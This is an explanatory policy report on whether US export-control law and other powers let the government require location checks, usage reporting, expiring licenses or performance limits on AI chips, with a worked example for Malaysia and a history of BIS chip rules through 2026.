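# Legal authority for requiring governance features on AI chips in the United States

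## On-chip governance features and what a legal mandate needs

On-chip governance features are functions in a chip's hardware, firmware (the low-level code a device loads at startup) or software that verify where the chip is, report how its owner uses it, or limit what it can do. AI chips are specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centers use to train and run AI systems. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, enforces those limits, but smugglers get around them. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

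The phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the report, ordinary products already have similar functions, such as the iPhone hardware that blocks unauthorized applications and Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Commercial security mostly protects a device's owner from outsiders, but a governance feature may have to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

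No federal statute yet requires chip companies to build in governance features. Whether the government could require one under its existing powers depends partly on whether the feature needs only a software update or a new chip.

### Location verification

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a location check as a timed exchange of messages. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

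The time gives a distance because the signal cannot outrun light. In optical fiber light covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, turns that speed into a ceiling:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × one-way travel time in ms

The landmark server measures the round trip, so a reply after 10 ms means the signal took at most 5 ms each way. At 200 km per ms over fiber, the chip can be at most 1,000 km from the server, and it may be much closer because congestion and detours add delay. This is often enough to catch smugglers. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 ms is not in China.

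Exact positions are harder to get because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Even without congestion, the packet takes 55 ms each way, so the delay would show only that the chip is within 11,050 km of the landmark. Using several landmarks narrows the location, because the chip must be in the area that is within range of all of them.

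An owner who slows the replies only widens the circle in which the chip could be, which itself looks suspicious. An owner trying to cheat gains more by speeding them up. A radio or satellite link can carry signals at closer to 300 km per millisecond, and at that speed a chip 1,500 km away could still answer in 10 ms. A regulator could close this gap by using the higher speed in the formula, but IAPS warns that correctly located chips would then fail the test often, perhaps more than half the time. Extracting the chip's key is a worse attack, because the owner can load the key into another device in a permitted country, and that device will answer the landmark while the real chip runs elsewhere.

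Location verification needs the least new technology of all the features. The chip must hold a key that its owner cannot read, sign messages with it and connect to a network, which recent data-center chips can already do. IAPS judged that software alone would probably be enough, and estimated that setup and several years of maintenance would cost under $1 million. Nvidia has since built such a check as an optional software update, available first on its Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The chip industry's trade association has nonetheless called location requirements potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

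### Usage reporting

Reports on chip use vary in how detailed and intrusive they are. In the least detailed kind, a chip counts its own activity, for instance in clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work), so that a developer can show how much computing went into an AI system. A more detailed report would separate AI training from other work. The most detailed kind would let a developer prove, for example, that a training run left out a forbidden dataset, without handing over the data or the code.

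Software can already roughly monitor chip use for owners who want it. Nvidia describes its fleet-monitoring service as an opt-in program that customers install themselves and that sends data on power, utilization and configuration to an online dashboard. A regulator could not rely on such a program with an unwilling owner, who could simply remove it. The chip would have to measure its use in a part that the owner cannot alter, and sign the result.

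Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has counters for operations and data transfers. However, its engineers designed them for debugging, and they are exposed through firmware interfaces. The counters would be adequate for a cooperative company under domestic rules. Ansari judges that metering able to withstand a determined owner still needs research and probably new hardware.

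### Expiring digital licenses

A digital license of this kind is a small file that the chip reads. It is separate from an export license, the government's permission to ship the chip abroad. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. A regulator signs a file that contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the identity number matches, that the license number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the signature is genuine. It records the license number so that nobody can reuse the file, and the chip then runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until its owner supplies another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running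 at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

The design needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, blocks a return to older firmware, and has some memory the owner cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features, and Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could bring the mechanism to existing chips within a year. However, the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. Each license would then have to last longer, so a smuggled chip would keep running longer after a regulator decided to cut it off.

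Firmware also does little against someone who opens the chip. CNAS estimated that the leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the hardware adequately, and in April 2026 Ansari described built-in off-switches as still in the research stage. Both assessments are consistent with Petrie's optimism if one distinguishes between kinds of attacker. The quick firmware version would stop a reseller or a thief, but a government laboratory might well get past it.

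Chip companies and their foreign customers have the most reason to dislike this feature, because whoever issues the licenses can switch the chips off. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches. Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they connect.

### Limits on performance and networking

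Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Limiting that exchange could therefore keep a chip out of a very large cluster while leaving it useful for smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit it. The maker can assemble chips into a fixed group, with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside. Alternatively, each chip can have a cap on how many other chips it will exchange data with, and only an authorized body can raise that cap.

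Both would need more than firmware to resist tampering. Enforcing a cap by withholding encryption keys, for example, requires circuits that encrypt the links between chips, and the H100 has such circuits only for its connection to the host computer. Ansari rates chip-level networking limits as speculative and adds that developers are learning to train across slow connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. A networking limit might be out of date by the time chips with it reached the market.

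Limits on a chip's own speed look easier to build. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that restrict an AI chip's access to its own memory while it runs. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance on some AI work by as much as 80%. The circuits added fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Because they are part of the silicon, a company can add them only to chips it has not yet manufactured.

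A rule that requires a firmware feature can take effect within months, and it can cover chips already in use if someone makes their owners install the update. A rule that requires a change to the silicon covers only future generations of chips, not those sold in the meantime.

### Who makes and runs the chips

US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and other companies make them. TSMC manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip may then be shipped more than once for testing before it reaches a customer, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. Server makers mount the chips on boards with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Data-center operators, including the big cloud companies, buy the servers, install updates and decide what connects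 to the internet.

The designer is the obvious company to regulate because it decides what circuits the chip contains and signs the firmware updates the chip accepts, while the fabricator works from the designer's plans. But after the sale, some features also depend on the operator. A location check fails if the operator disconnects the network, and a digital license expires if nobody requests the next one. A working scheme might therefore need to impose a duty on the operator too, which may be a foreign company running chips that went from Taiwan to Malaysia and never entered the United States.

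### What makes a requirement a mandate

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, as the Supreme Court stated in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The President also has some powers under the Constitution, but they are limited. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Court held that he needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had neither. A mandate, meaning a binding duty to include a feature, therefore has to rest on a legal text that supplies five things.

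A legal mandate needs government authority over both the company and the particular chip. Authority over the company is easy to establish for Nvidia, a US corporation, and much harder for a fabricator in Taiwan or an operator in Malaysia. An agency's authority to regulate Nvidia's exports does not by itself cover the chips Nvidia sells to a data center in Ohio.

The power to require that a chip be built with a given feature is separate from the power to control where the chip may go, and it is probably the hardest power to find in existing law. A bill can grant it explicitly. The March 2026 House committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), provides that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" covered chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Even that wording would not guarantee an on-chip feature, because the bill's definition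 of a mechanism includes periodic audits at the customer's site.

The agency must then follow a lawful procedure. For most federal rules, this means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and giving reasons for the final version, although Congress has exempted some fields from those steps. The mandate also needs a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of the right to export. Otherwise, a company can ignore it without consequence.

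The government can also get features onto chips without a mandate, by making them a license condition, which an exporter must meet to use an export license. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes location and customer checks that exporters could carry out voluntarily or because BIS made them a condition of export. A company can avoid the condition by not exporting, and chips sold in the United States are unaffected. Still, a designer with large foreign sales may find it cheaper to put the same firmware in every chip than to maintain two versions, and the condition would then have some of the effect of a mandate.

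An incentive leaves the company freer to decline. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it asked for proposals for exempting chips with built-in limits on training large AI models, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A company that declined to add such limits would have stayed under the rules that already applied to it.

The government acts as a customer when it sets a purchase term. Section 5949 of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, and National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* describes the rule that procurement officials proposed in February 2026 to carry it out. Section 5949 excludes suppliers but does not require any feature. A similar term could limit federal purchases to AI chips with location verification,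 but a designer that did not want federal business could ignore it.

Companies also set terms for their customers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where the chips are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The providers may have little choice, but Nvidia set the requirement itself and can drop it.

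Lawyers and policy analysts who want a true mandate can take one of three views about its legal basis. The first is that export-control law already suffices, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS set the terms on which chips leave the country, and those terms can include a governance feature. The second is that the President's other powers, over emergencies, defense production and federal purchasing, could fill the gaps in export law, chiefly for chips that stay in the United States. The third is that Congress must authorize the mandate, which it may soon do in some form. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill.

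## The view that export-control law already gives the power

The view that BIS needs no new law rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act's text supports this view well for chips that a company wants to export, but much less well for chips that stay in the United States.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes this view in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, is more guarded. It ranks export controls second among existing powers that could help the government oversee advanced AI and its hardware, behind the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. But it concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

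### ECRA's grants of power

Section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lists the aims of export controls. The government should restrict exports only after considering the effect on the economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security or significantly further foreign policy. Other aims include preserving US military superiority, keeping US companies competitive abroad, and having the means to monitor exports and intercept unapproved transfers. The section's last paragraph allows the government to use its export powers only to further all of these aims.

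A location check fits the monitoring aim closely. The necessity clause also supports requiring one, since a rule that lets verified chips through restricts fewer exports than a flat ban. The competitiveness aim counts against the requirement if foreign customers distrust US chips that report their location, and BIS would have to weigh that. Still, the aims are so general that they would probably affect how BIS justified a rule more than whether it could issue one.

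The central power is in section 4812 of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. It requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. The chapter defines these terms broadly. Nvidia exports a chip by shipping it from California to Malaysia, and a Malaysian company reexports it by sending it on to Indonesia. An in-country transfer happens when the chip gets a new end user or end use without leaving Malaysia. US authority therefore continues after the chip arrives. It can also cover chips from Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign goods made with US technology.

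Section 4812 also gives the President power over what Americans do, as opposed to what they ship. But that power covers only six listed subjects, such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. Designing an AI chip for general sale is not on the list, so any argument for requiring a feature has to rely on the power over exports and transfers.

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code sets out powers that BIS exercises for the Secretary of Commerce. The most useful here is the power to require licenses or other authorizations, including by "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons". Congress did not list the permitted conditions, so the wording does not rule out a technical one.

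BIS may also require any information it needs to run the controls, which would support requiring usage reports. It may also require that controlled items be identified where feasible. A chip that signs messages with its own key identifies itself more reliably than a label does, though Congress probably had labels and paperwork in mind. The next section of the U.S. Code, *Administration of export controls*, includes procedures for monitoring end use among the matters that agencies review and approve, so Congress evidently expected the government to keep track of goods after delivery.

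A bolder argument relies on BIS's power to "require measures for compliance" with export controls, because that clause does not mention licenses. Smugglers can buy chips from a warehouse in the United States as well as from one in Singapore, so on this argument a location check in every advanced chip is a measure for compliance, wherever the first buyer is.

The last clause of the list allows BIS to take any other action that is necessary to carry out the subchapter and that the law does not prohibit. This would help with supporting tasks, such as running the landmark servers that time the chips' replies, but the subchapter is about exports. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political weight. Both objections would apply to a requirement covering every chip sold domestically,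 but a condition on an export license would be much less vulnerable to them because Congress expressly mentioned such conditions.

### The tools available to BIS

BIS decides which goods need a license mainly through the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries. An entry describes a product by its technical properties. For AI chips the main property is total processing performance (TPP):

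TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The strictest category for data-center chips starts at 4,800. ECRA doesn't limit the properties that a control-list entry can use to describe a chip, so BIS could add a governance feature. A chip above 4,800 with a secure location check could then face lighter controls than an otherwise identical chip without one.

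License conditions work case by case. An exporter applies, BIS and other agencies review the buyer, and BIS can approve the sale on stated terms. BIS's January 2026 terms for certain chips going to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), require an outside laboratory to check each shipment's technical capabilities before it leaves the United States. BIS could also require that the chips answer location checks, and it could suspend or revoke the license if the chips stopped answering. Case-by-case licensing suits a large sale to a known data center, but it would be slow for thousands of smaller sales.

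A license exception is better suited to large numbers of shipments because it is a standing permission that lets anyone who meets its terms ship without applying for a license. Section 4813 lets BIS create exceptions "as warranted" to further ECRA's objectives. A single exception could cover every chip model with the required feature, and a company that added the feature would be able to sell its chips faster.

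BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a license for a particular product, destination or customer. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about shipping its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, weeks before BIS issued a general rule. A letter takes effect without public comment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS has recently extended the practice to chips that might end up in foreign data centers serving Chinese companies. BIS could use a letter to require a license for chips that lack a location check, then offer Nvidia the license on condition that it add the check. It could not use a letter to order the check directly, because the power to send a letter covers only the need for a license.

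### Export rules that have changed products

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with an interconnect (the link through which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that speed. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia found it worthwhile to build a chip that fell below the threshold, though the government had not ordered a redesign.

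This supports the claim that export rules can quickly influence chip design, but it is weaker evidence that they can get a governance feature onto a chip. Nvidia changed only the number that triggered the license requirement and left the chip almost as useful for AI. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). The A800 has a TPP of about 4,990, just above the threshold, so it then needed a license too. Nvidia had also kept selling the faster A100 in the United States, which shows that an export rule can lead to a separate foreign version without changing the domestic chip.

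Encryption rules come closer to regulating features. The control list covers many products that encrypt data with keys longer than 56 bits, but BIS treats them differently depending on what they do. A company can classify many ordinary products itself and export them under a license exception. For some others, including certain encryption chips and network equipment, it must first submit technical details to BIS and wait 30 days. Some products whose main function is unrelated to computing, communications or security fall outside the encryption controls.

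The government once used export controls to encourage a product feature. Under a December 1996 rule, companies could export 56-bit encryption for up to two years if they committed to developing products with key recovery, a way for authorities to obtain the decryption key. The government abandoned that condition in 1998. The arrangement closely resembles a license exception for chips with location checks, but it is only indirect evidence of what ECRA allows because it predates that law. The earlier export statute had lapsed, and the Commerce Department was relying on emergency powers.

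Burga prefers a more successful example from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from the usual export restrictions if a company encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer and advertise services that meet the standard. However, their customers wanted encryption anyway. A location check mainly serves the regulator, so the reward from BIS would have to be the main reason for companies to add one.

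### Conditional export controls

Burga's proposal would turn this kind of reward into a rule for AI chips. It uses License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), which BIS created in January 2025. Under LPP, a company in a country facing partial restrictions could receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s, worth $42.5 million) without a license. LPP set no limit for the country as a whole. Burga considered this an obvious loophole for smugglers, who can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and use its annual allowance.

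He would cut the allowance to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in less trusted countries and those where he suspects smuggling. A buyer there could still receive the full 1,700, but only if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate from BIS. The certificate would apply to a chip model, so a designer would not need a new one for each shipment.

Under the draft text, from 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify by letting the exporter and BIS check regularly, for instance monthly, that nobody had moved it to a forbidden destination. From ten months after publication, it could instead qualify by becoming much less useful for prohibited work, for instance by slowing down when an operating license lapses. In either case, the feature must be costly to defeat and must either resist tampering or reveal it. The exporter must report any successful attack, and BIS could withdraw the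 certificate.

The first deadline looks feasible because recent chips can already respond to location checks, but the second looks optimistic because CNAS expected hardening the hardware to take at least 18 months. Burga accepts that some mechanisms need years of research, which is partly why he prefers an incentive to a general requirement. But he thinks even a blanket requirement for location checks on export-grade chips would be reasonable.

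Certification would also need people to test the chips, and BIS is short of staff. Burga puts the burden of proof on chip companies, which could hire independent evaluators or pay outsiders to find flaws. BIS could not charge the companies for its own reviews, because section 4815 of the U.S. Code forbids fees for considering a license application or similar request.

The bigger problem is that LPP no longer exists. It belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and removed LPP with it, according to Holland & Knight's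 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rescission also abolished a special authorization for trusted data centers, which Burga had cited as his closest precedent because applicants had to show that they could verify that chips had not left the approved country.

BIS can still create exceptions and still uses them for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that an exception for chip manufacturing survived the November changes. BIS could therefore write a new exception for certified chips, but the proposal would have a different effect today. Burga's list of risky destinations includes India and the Philippines, but BIS now requires no license for a chip merely because it is going to either country. An exception for those two countries would have no effect unless BIS first added them to its own list.

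Most buyers in Malaysia now need a license for even one chip, so letting them have 1,700 certified chips a year without a license would loosen the controls. Burga argued that his plan carried little security risk because, even if someone defeated the certified chips' protections, buyers would get no more chips than LPP already allowed. That reasoning would not apply to these Malaysian buyers, so the case for exempting them would depend much more on how well the security features worked.

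### A worked example: Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has part of the rule it would need to exempt shipments to Malaysia from licensing only if the chips responded to location checks. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. It exempts shipments to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if the supplier sends BIS reports. The reports must be monthly and contain detailed product information, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

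BIS would replace that exemption with one that depended on location checks. Leaving the old one in place would let a US cloud company keep supplying its Malaysian data centers with chips without location checks. The table gives the legal basis, the party bound and the penalty at each step, and its section numbers refer to title 50 of the U.S. Code.

| Step | Legal basis | Party bound | Penalty for a violation |
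|---|---|---|---|
| BIS requires a license for Malaysia | § 4812(a)(1) and § 4813(a)(5) | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips | A civil fine, loss of export rights or, for a willful violation, criminal prosecution |
| BIS exempts chips that answer location checks | § 4813(a)(14), with conditions under (a)(5) | Only suppliers that use the exemption | The same, since a supplier whose chips lack the feature has shipped without a license |
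| The supplier certifies the feature and reports the results of the checks | § 4813(a)(7) and (8) | The supplier | The same, for a false certificate or a missing report |
| The data center keeps the chips connected and answering | § 4813(a)(5)(A) | The operator, if the exemption's terms include it | The same in law; in practice, mainly loss of access to US goods |
| Someone resells the chips or moves them to China without permission | § 4813(a)(3) | The seller or mover, and anyone who knowingly helps | The same |

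The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* puts the maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At Burga's implied price of $25,000 a chip, a shipment of 1,000 chips is worth $25 million, so the maximum civil fine would be $50 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, a willful violator also faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, if an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

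The supplier would remain responsible for its certificate after delivery. ECRA treats a statement to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect, and the person who made it must report any material change immediately. If Nvidia certified that its chips answered location checks and later learned that customers could forge the replies, it would have to tell BIS, even if the certificate was true at shipment.

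The operator's duty is the weakest step. A Malaysian company may have no US assets from which to collect a fine, but BIS can issue an order denying it export privileges. Other businesses would then break the law by taking part in US-regulated exports with it. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. An operator that needs replacement parts and the next generation of chips may fear losing export privileges more than a fine.

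A missed reply could result from an ordinary network failure, so it would not by itself prove smuggling. The rule would need to state how long a chip may go without replying and what happens after that. BIS could then ask for an inspection, suspend the operator's exemption, or send its suppliers an "is informed" letter requiring a license for further shipments.

The operator could also challenge the duty in principle, since keeping a chip online is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. WilmerHale raises a related doubt about the November rule, which restricts the computing power that foreign data centers may provide to Chinese companies. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The Malaysian condition is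 easier to defend, because BIS would be setting terms for the chip's delivery, and a buyer that disliked them could ask its supplier to apply for an ordinary license.

### What a company could still refuse

Because designers have that choice, the arrangement is not a mandate. A designer could keep selling chips without the feature by applying for individual licenses and accepting the delay, or by making a weaker chip that stays below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800. It could also sell more in Germany or Japan, where the destination rules require no license for ordinary sales, so an exemption would have no value.

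BIS could reduce those options by requiring licenses for more countries. The AI Diffusion Rule did so for nearly the whole world, which made its exceptions valuable. Since November 2026 the controls have been narrower, and BIS has had less leverage over design. A broader license requirement would restore that leverage, but it would also impose the economic costs that section 4811 directs BIS to consider.

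Even a worldwide license requirement would not cover a company that sold its chips only in the United States, because the company would need no export license that BIS could withhold. ECRA treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, but selling a finished chip to an American data center is not such a release. To require a feature on that chip, BIS would have to rely on the "measures for compliance" clause and argue that any powerful chip might one day leave the country.

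## What AI chip exporters have been required to do so far

Since 2023, BIS has told exporters of AI chips how many they may sell, whom they must vet and what their customers may do with the chips after delivery. None of its published rules has required a function on the chip itself. The theory that export-control law already lets BIS require one therefore has no direct precedent among AI chips.

### From the 2023 request to the 2025 action plan

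The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the idea of on-chip governance features in October 2023, in the rule that brought Nvidia's A800 under a license requirement. BIS asked for proposals on chips with built-in limits but did not require anyone to build them. The request was about limiting large clusters, which would probably take new hardware, rather than about simpler location checks.

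In March 2024 BIS officials said they had no immediate plans to require location tracking or other monitoring hardware, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said someone would first have to show that the technology was workable. He had spent a lot of time at the Pentagon trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers and had found it harder than people think. Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing, said BIS expected companies to investigate where their chips were going, "but we're not mandating that specific tracking."

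These were practical objections. Estevez spoke as if BIS could consider a mandate once the technology worked, which modestly supports the view that existing law would allow one. But he was answering a question at a news conference, not giving a considered legal opinion, and nobody had asked him which section of the statute he would use.

The Biden administration issued two much more demanding rules in January 2025, its last month in office. The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power most countries could receive. It also let large cloud companies build data centers abroad more freely if they limited how much of their computing power they placed there. A company with the broadest authorization had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. These conditions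 applied to a company's entire fleet of chips, but companies could have met them with ordinary chips. Companies never had to meet most of the rule's terms, because BIS gave up enforcing it two days before the main compliance date.

The other January 2025 rule applied to chip fabricators. BIS wrote it after a TSMC-made component turned up in an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. Fabricators had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless it came from an approved designer, or a trusted fabricator or packaging company confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule made companies count and report transistors, but it didn't require them to add any features to the chips.

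Location verification entered official policy in July 2025 with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to "explore" using new and existing location verification features to make sure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. It did not require companies to do anything.

The next month, Nvidia publicly opposed a more intrusive idea, the kill switch. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That argument applies most strongly to a remote off-switch. An attacker could do much less with a check that only reports a chip's location, and the Action Plan had mentioned nothing stronger than such a check.

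### The January 2026 rule for sales to China

Meanwhile, the government changed its policy on chip exports to China more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The administration relented that summer. On December 8 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress rated six times as powerful as the H20, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025).

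The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into a regulation on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip meets two limits:

total processing performance (TPP) < 21,000

total memory bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second

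Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this excludes chips designed only for export, so Nvidia could not qualify by making another version for China. The condition would also make it harder to require a new circuit for these sales, because a redesigned H200 might no longer count as the product already on the market. A firmware feature would be easier to require. The rule does not forbid changes to the model's specifications since launch, but the applicant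 must explain them.

Several certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order and will not take factory capacity away from chips for US customers. There is also a cap on volume, which the regulation expresses in computing power:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers by then, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau, or a third of the combined total. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap by products shipped instead of computing power, but the two methods give the same answer for a single chip model because every unit has the same TPP.

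Other conditions concern how the buyer runs its business. The exporter must give BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and of the site's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer must not transfer model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, to users who were not disclosed in the application. This condition applies to what people make with the chips, and it continues long after the chips arrive. Morgan Lewis calls the attention to remote users a significant departure from BIS's earlier position on remote access.

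The rule's only technical inspection takes place before shipment. An independent US laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter declared. Chips can pass without a location check, usage meter or digital license. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale apart from its fee, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time.

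Under the rule, BIS will routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate." BIS could cite that phrase when asking an exporter for location data, particularly if the chips could already supply it. But the phrase describes how BIS will check certifications, so it would be a weak basis for ordering a company to build a new feature.

The rule is still useful evidence for the existing-law view. BIS relied on the same ECRA powers over licenses and exports that a governance condition would use, and it put the rule into force the day it was published, without first taking comments. If ECRA allows BIS to restrict where a Chinese company sends its model weights, a condition that the chip report its location seems no more remote from export control. A company could object that the existing conditions regulate conduct after a sale, whereas a feature requirement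 changes the product. BIS has not yet had to answer that objection for an AI chip.

### The terms of the H200 licenses

Export licenses are normally confidential, so the public knows the H200 terms mainly from news reports and congressional disclosures. An individual license could contain a technical condition that is not in the January rule, but the reported disputes were about customers and quantities.

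The most contested term was the duty to vet customers. In February 2026 the government was ready to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy H200 chips, but Nvidia had not accepted the vetting requirement as drafted, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026). Nvidia said that it was an intermediary and could not accept or reject conditions on its own, since its customers would also have to comply. It also said the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or buyers would turn to foreign chips.

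Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) gives more detail on the drafts, relaying reporting by the news site Semafor. Before shipping, sellers would have had to find out who would rent computing power from the buyer. Orders above a few thousand chips would also have triggered a background check on the buyer. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called the requirement to identify cloud customers a deal-killer. Nvidia also wanted to raise the threshold for background checks to tens of thousands of chips. On a January call, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with the President and that "he wants this to go fast."

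Chinese buyers also gave feedback on the Commerce Department's proposed conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of Teter's closed-door testimony to four members of Congress on December 2, 2026. According to the summary, Commerce shared the conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia sent them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and the Chinese companies suggested edits. Teter then presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies, at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce.

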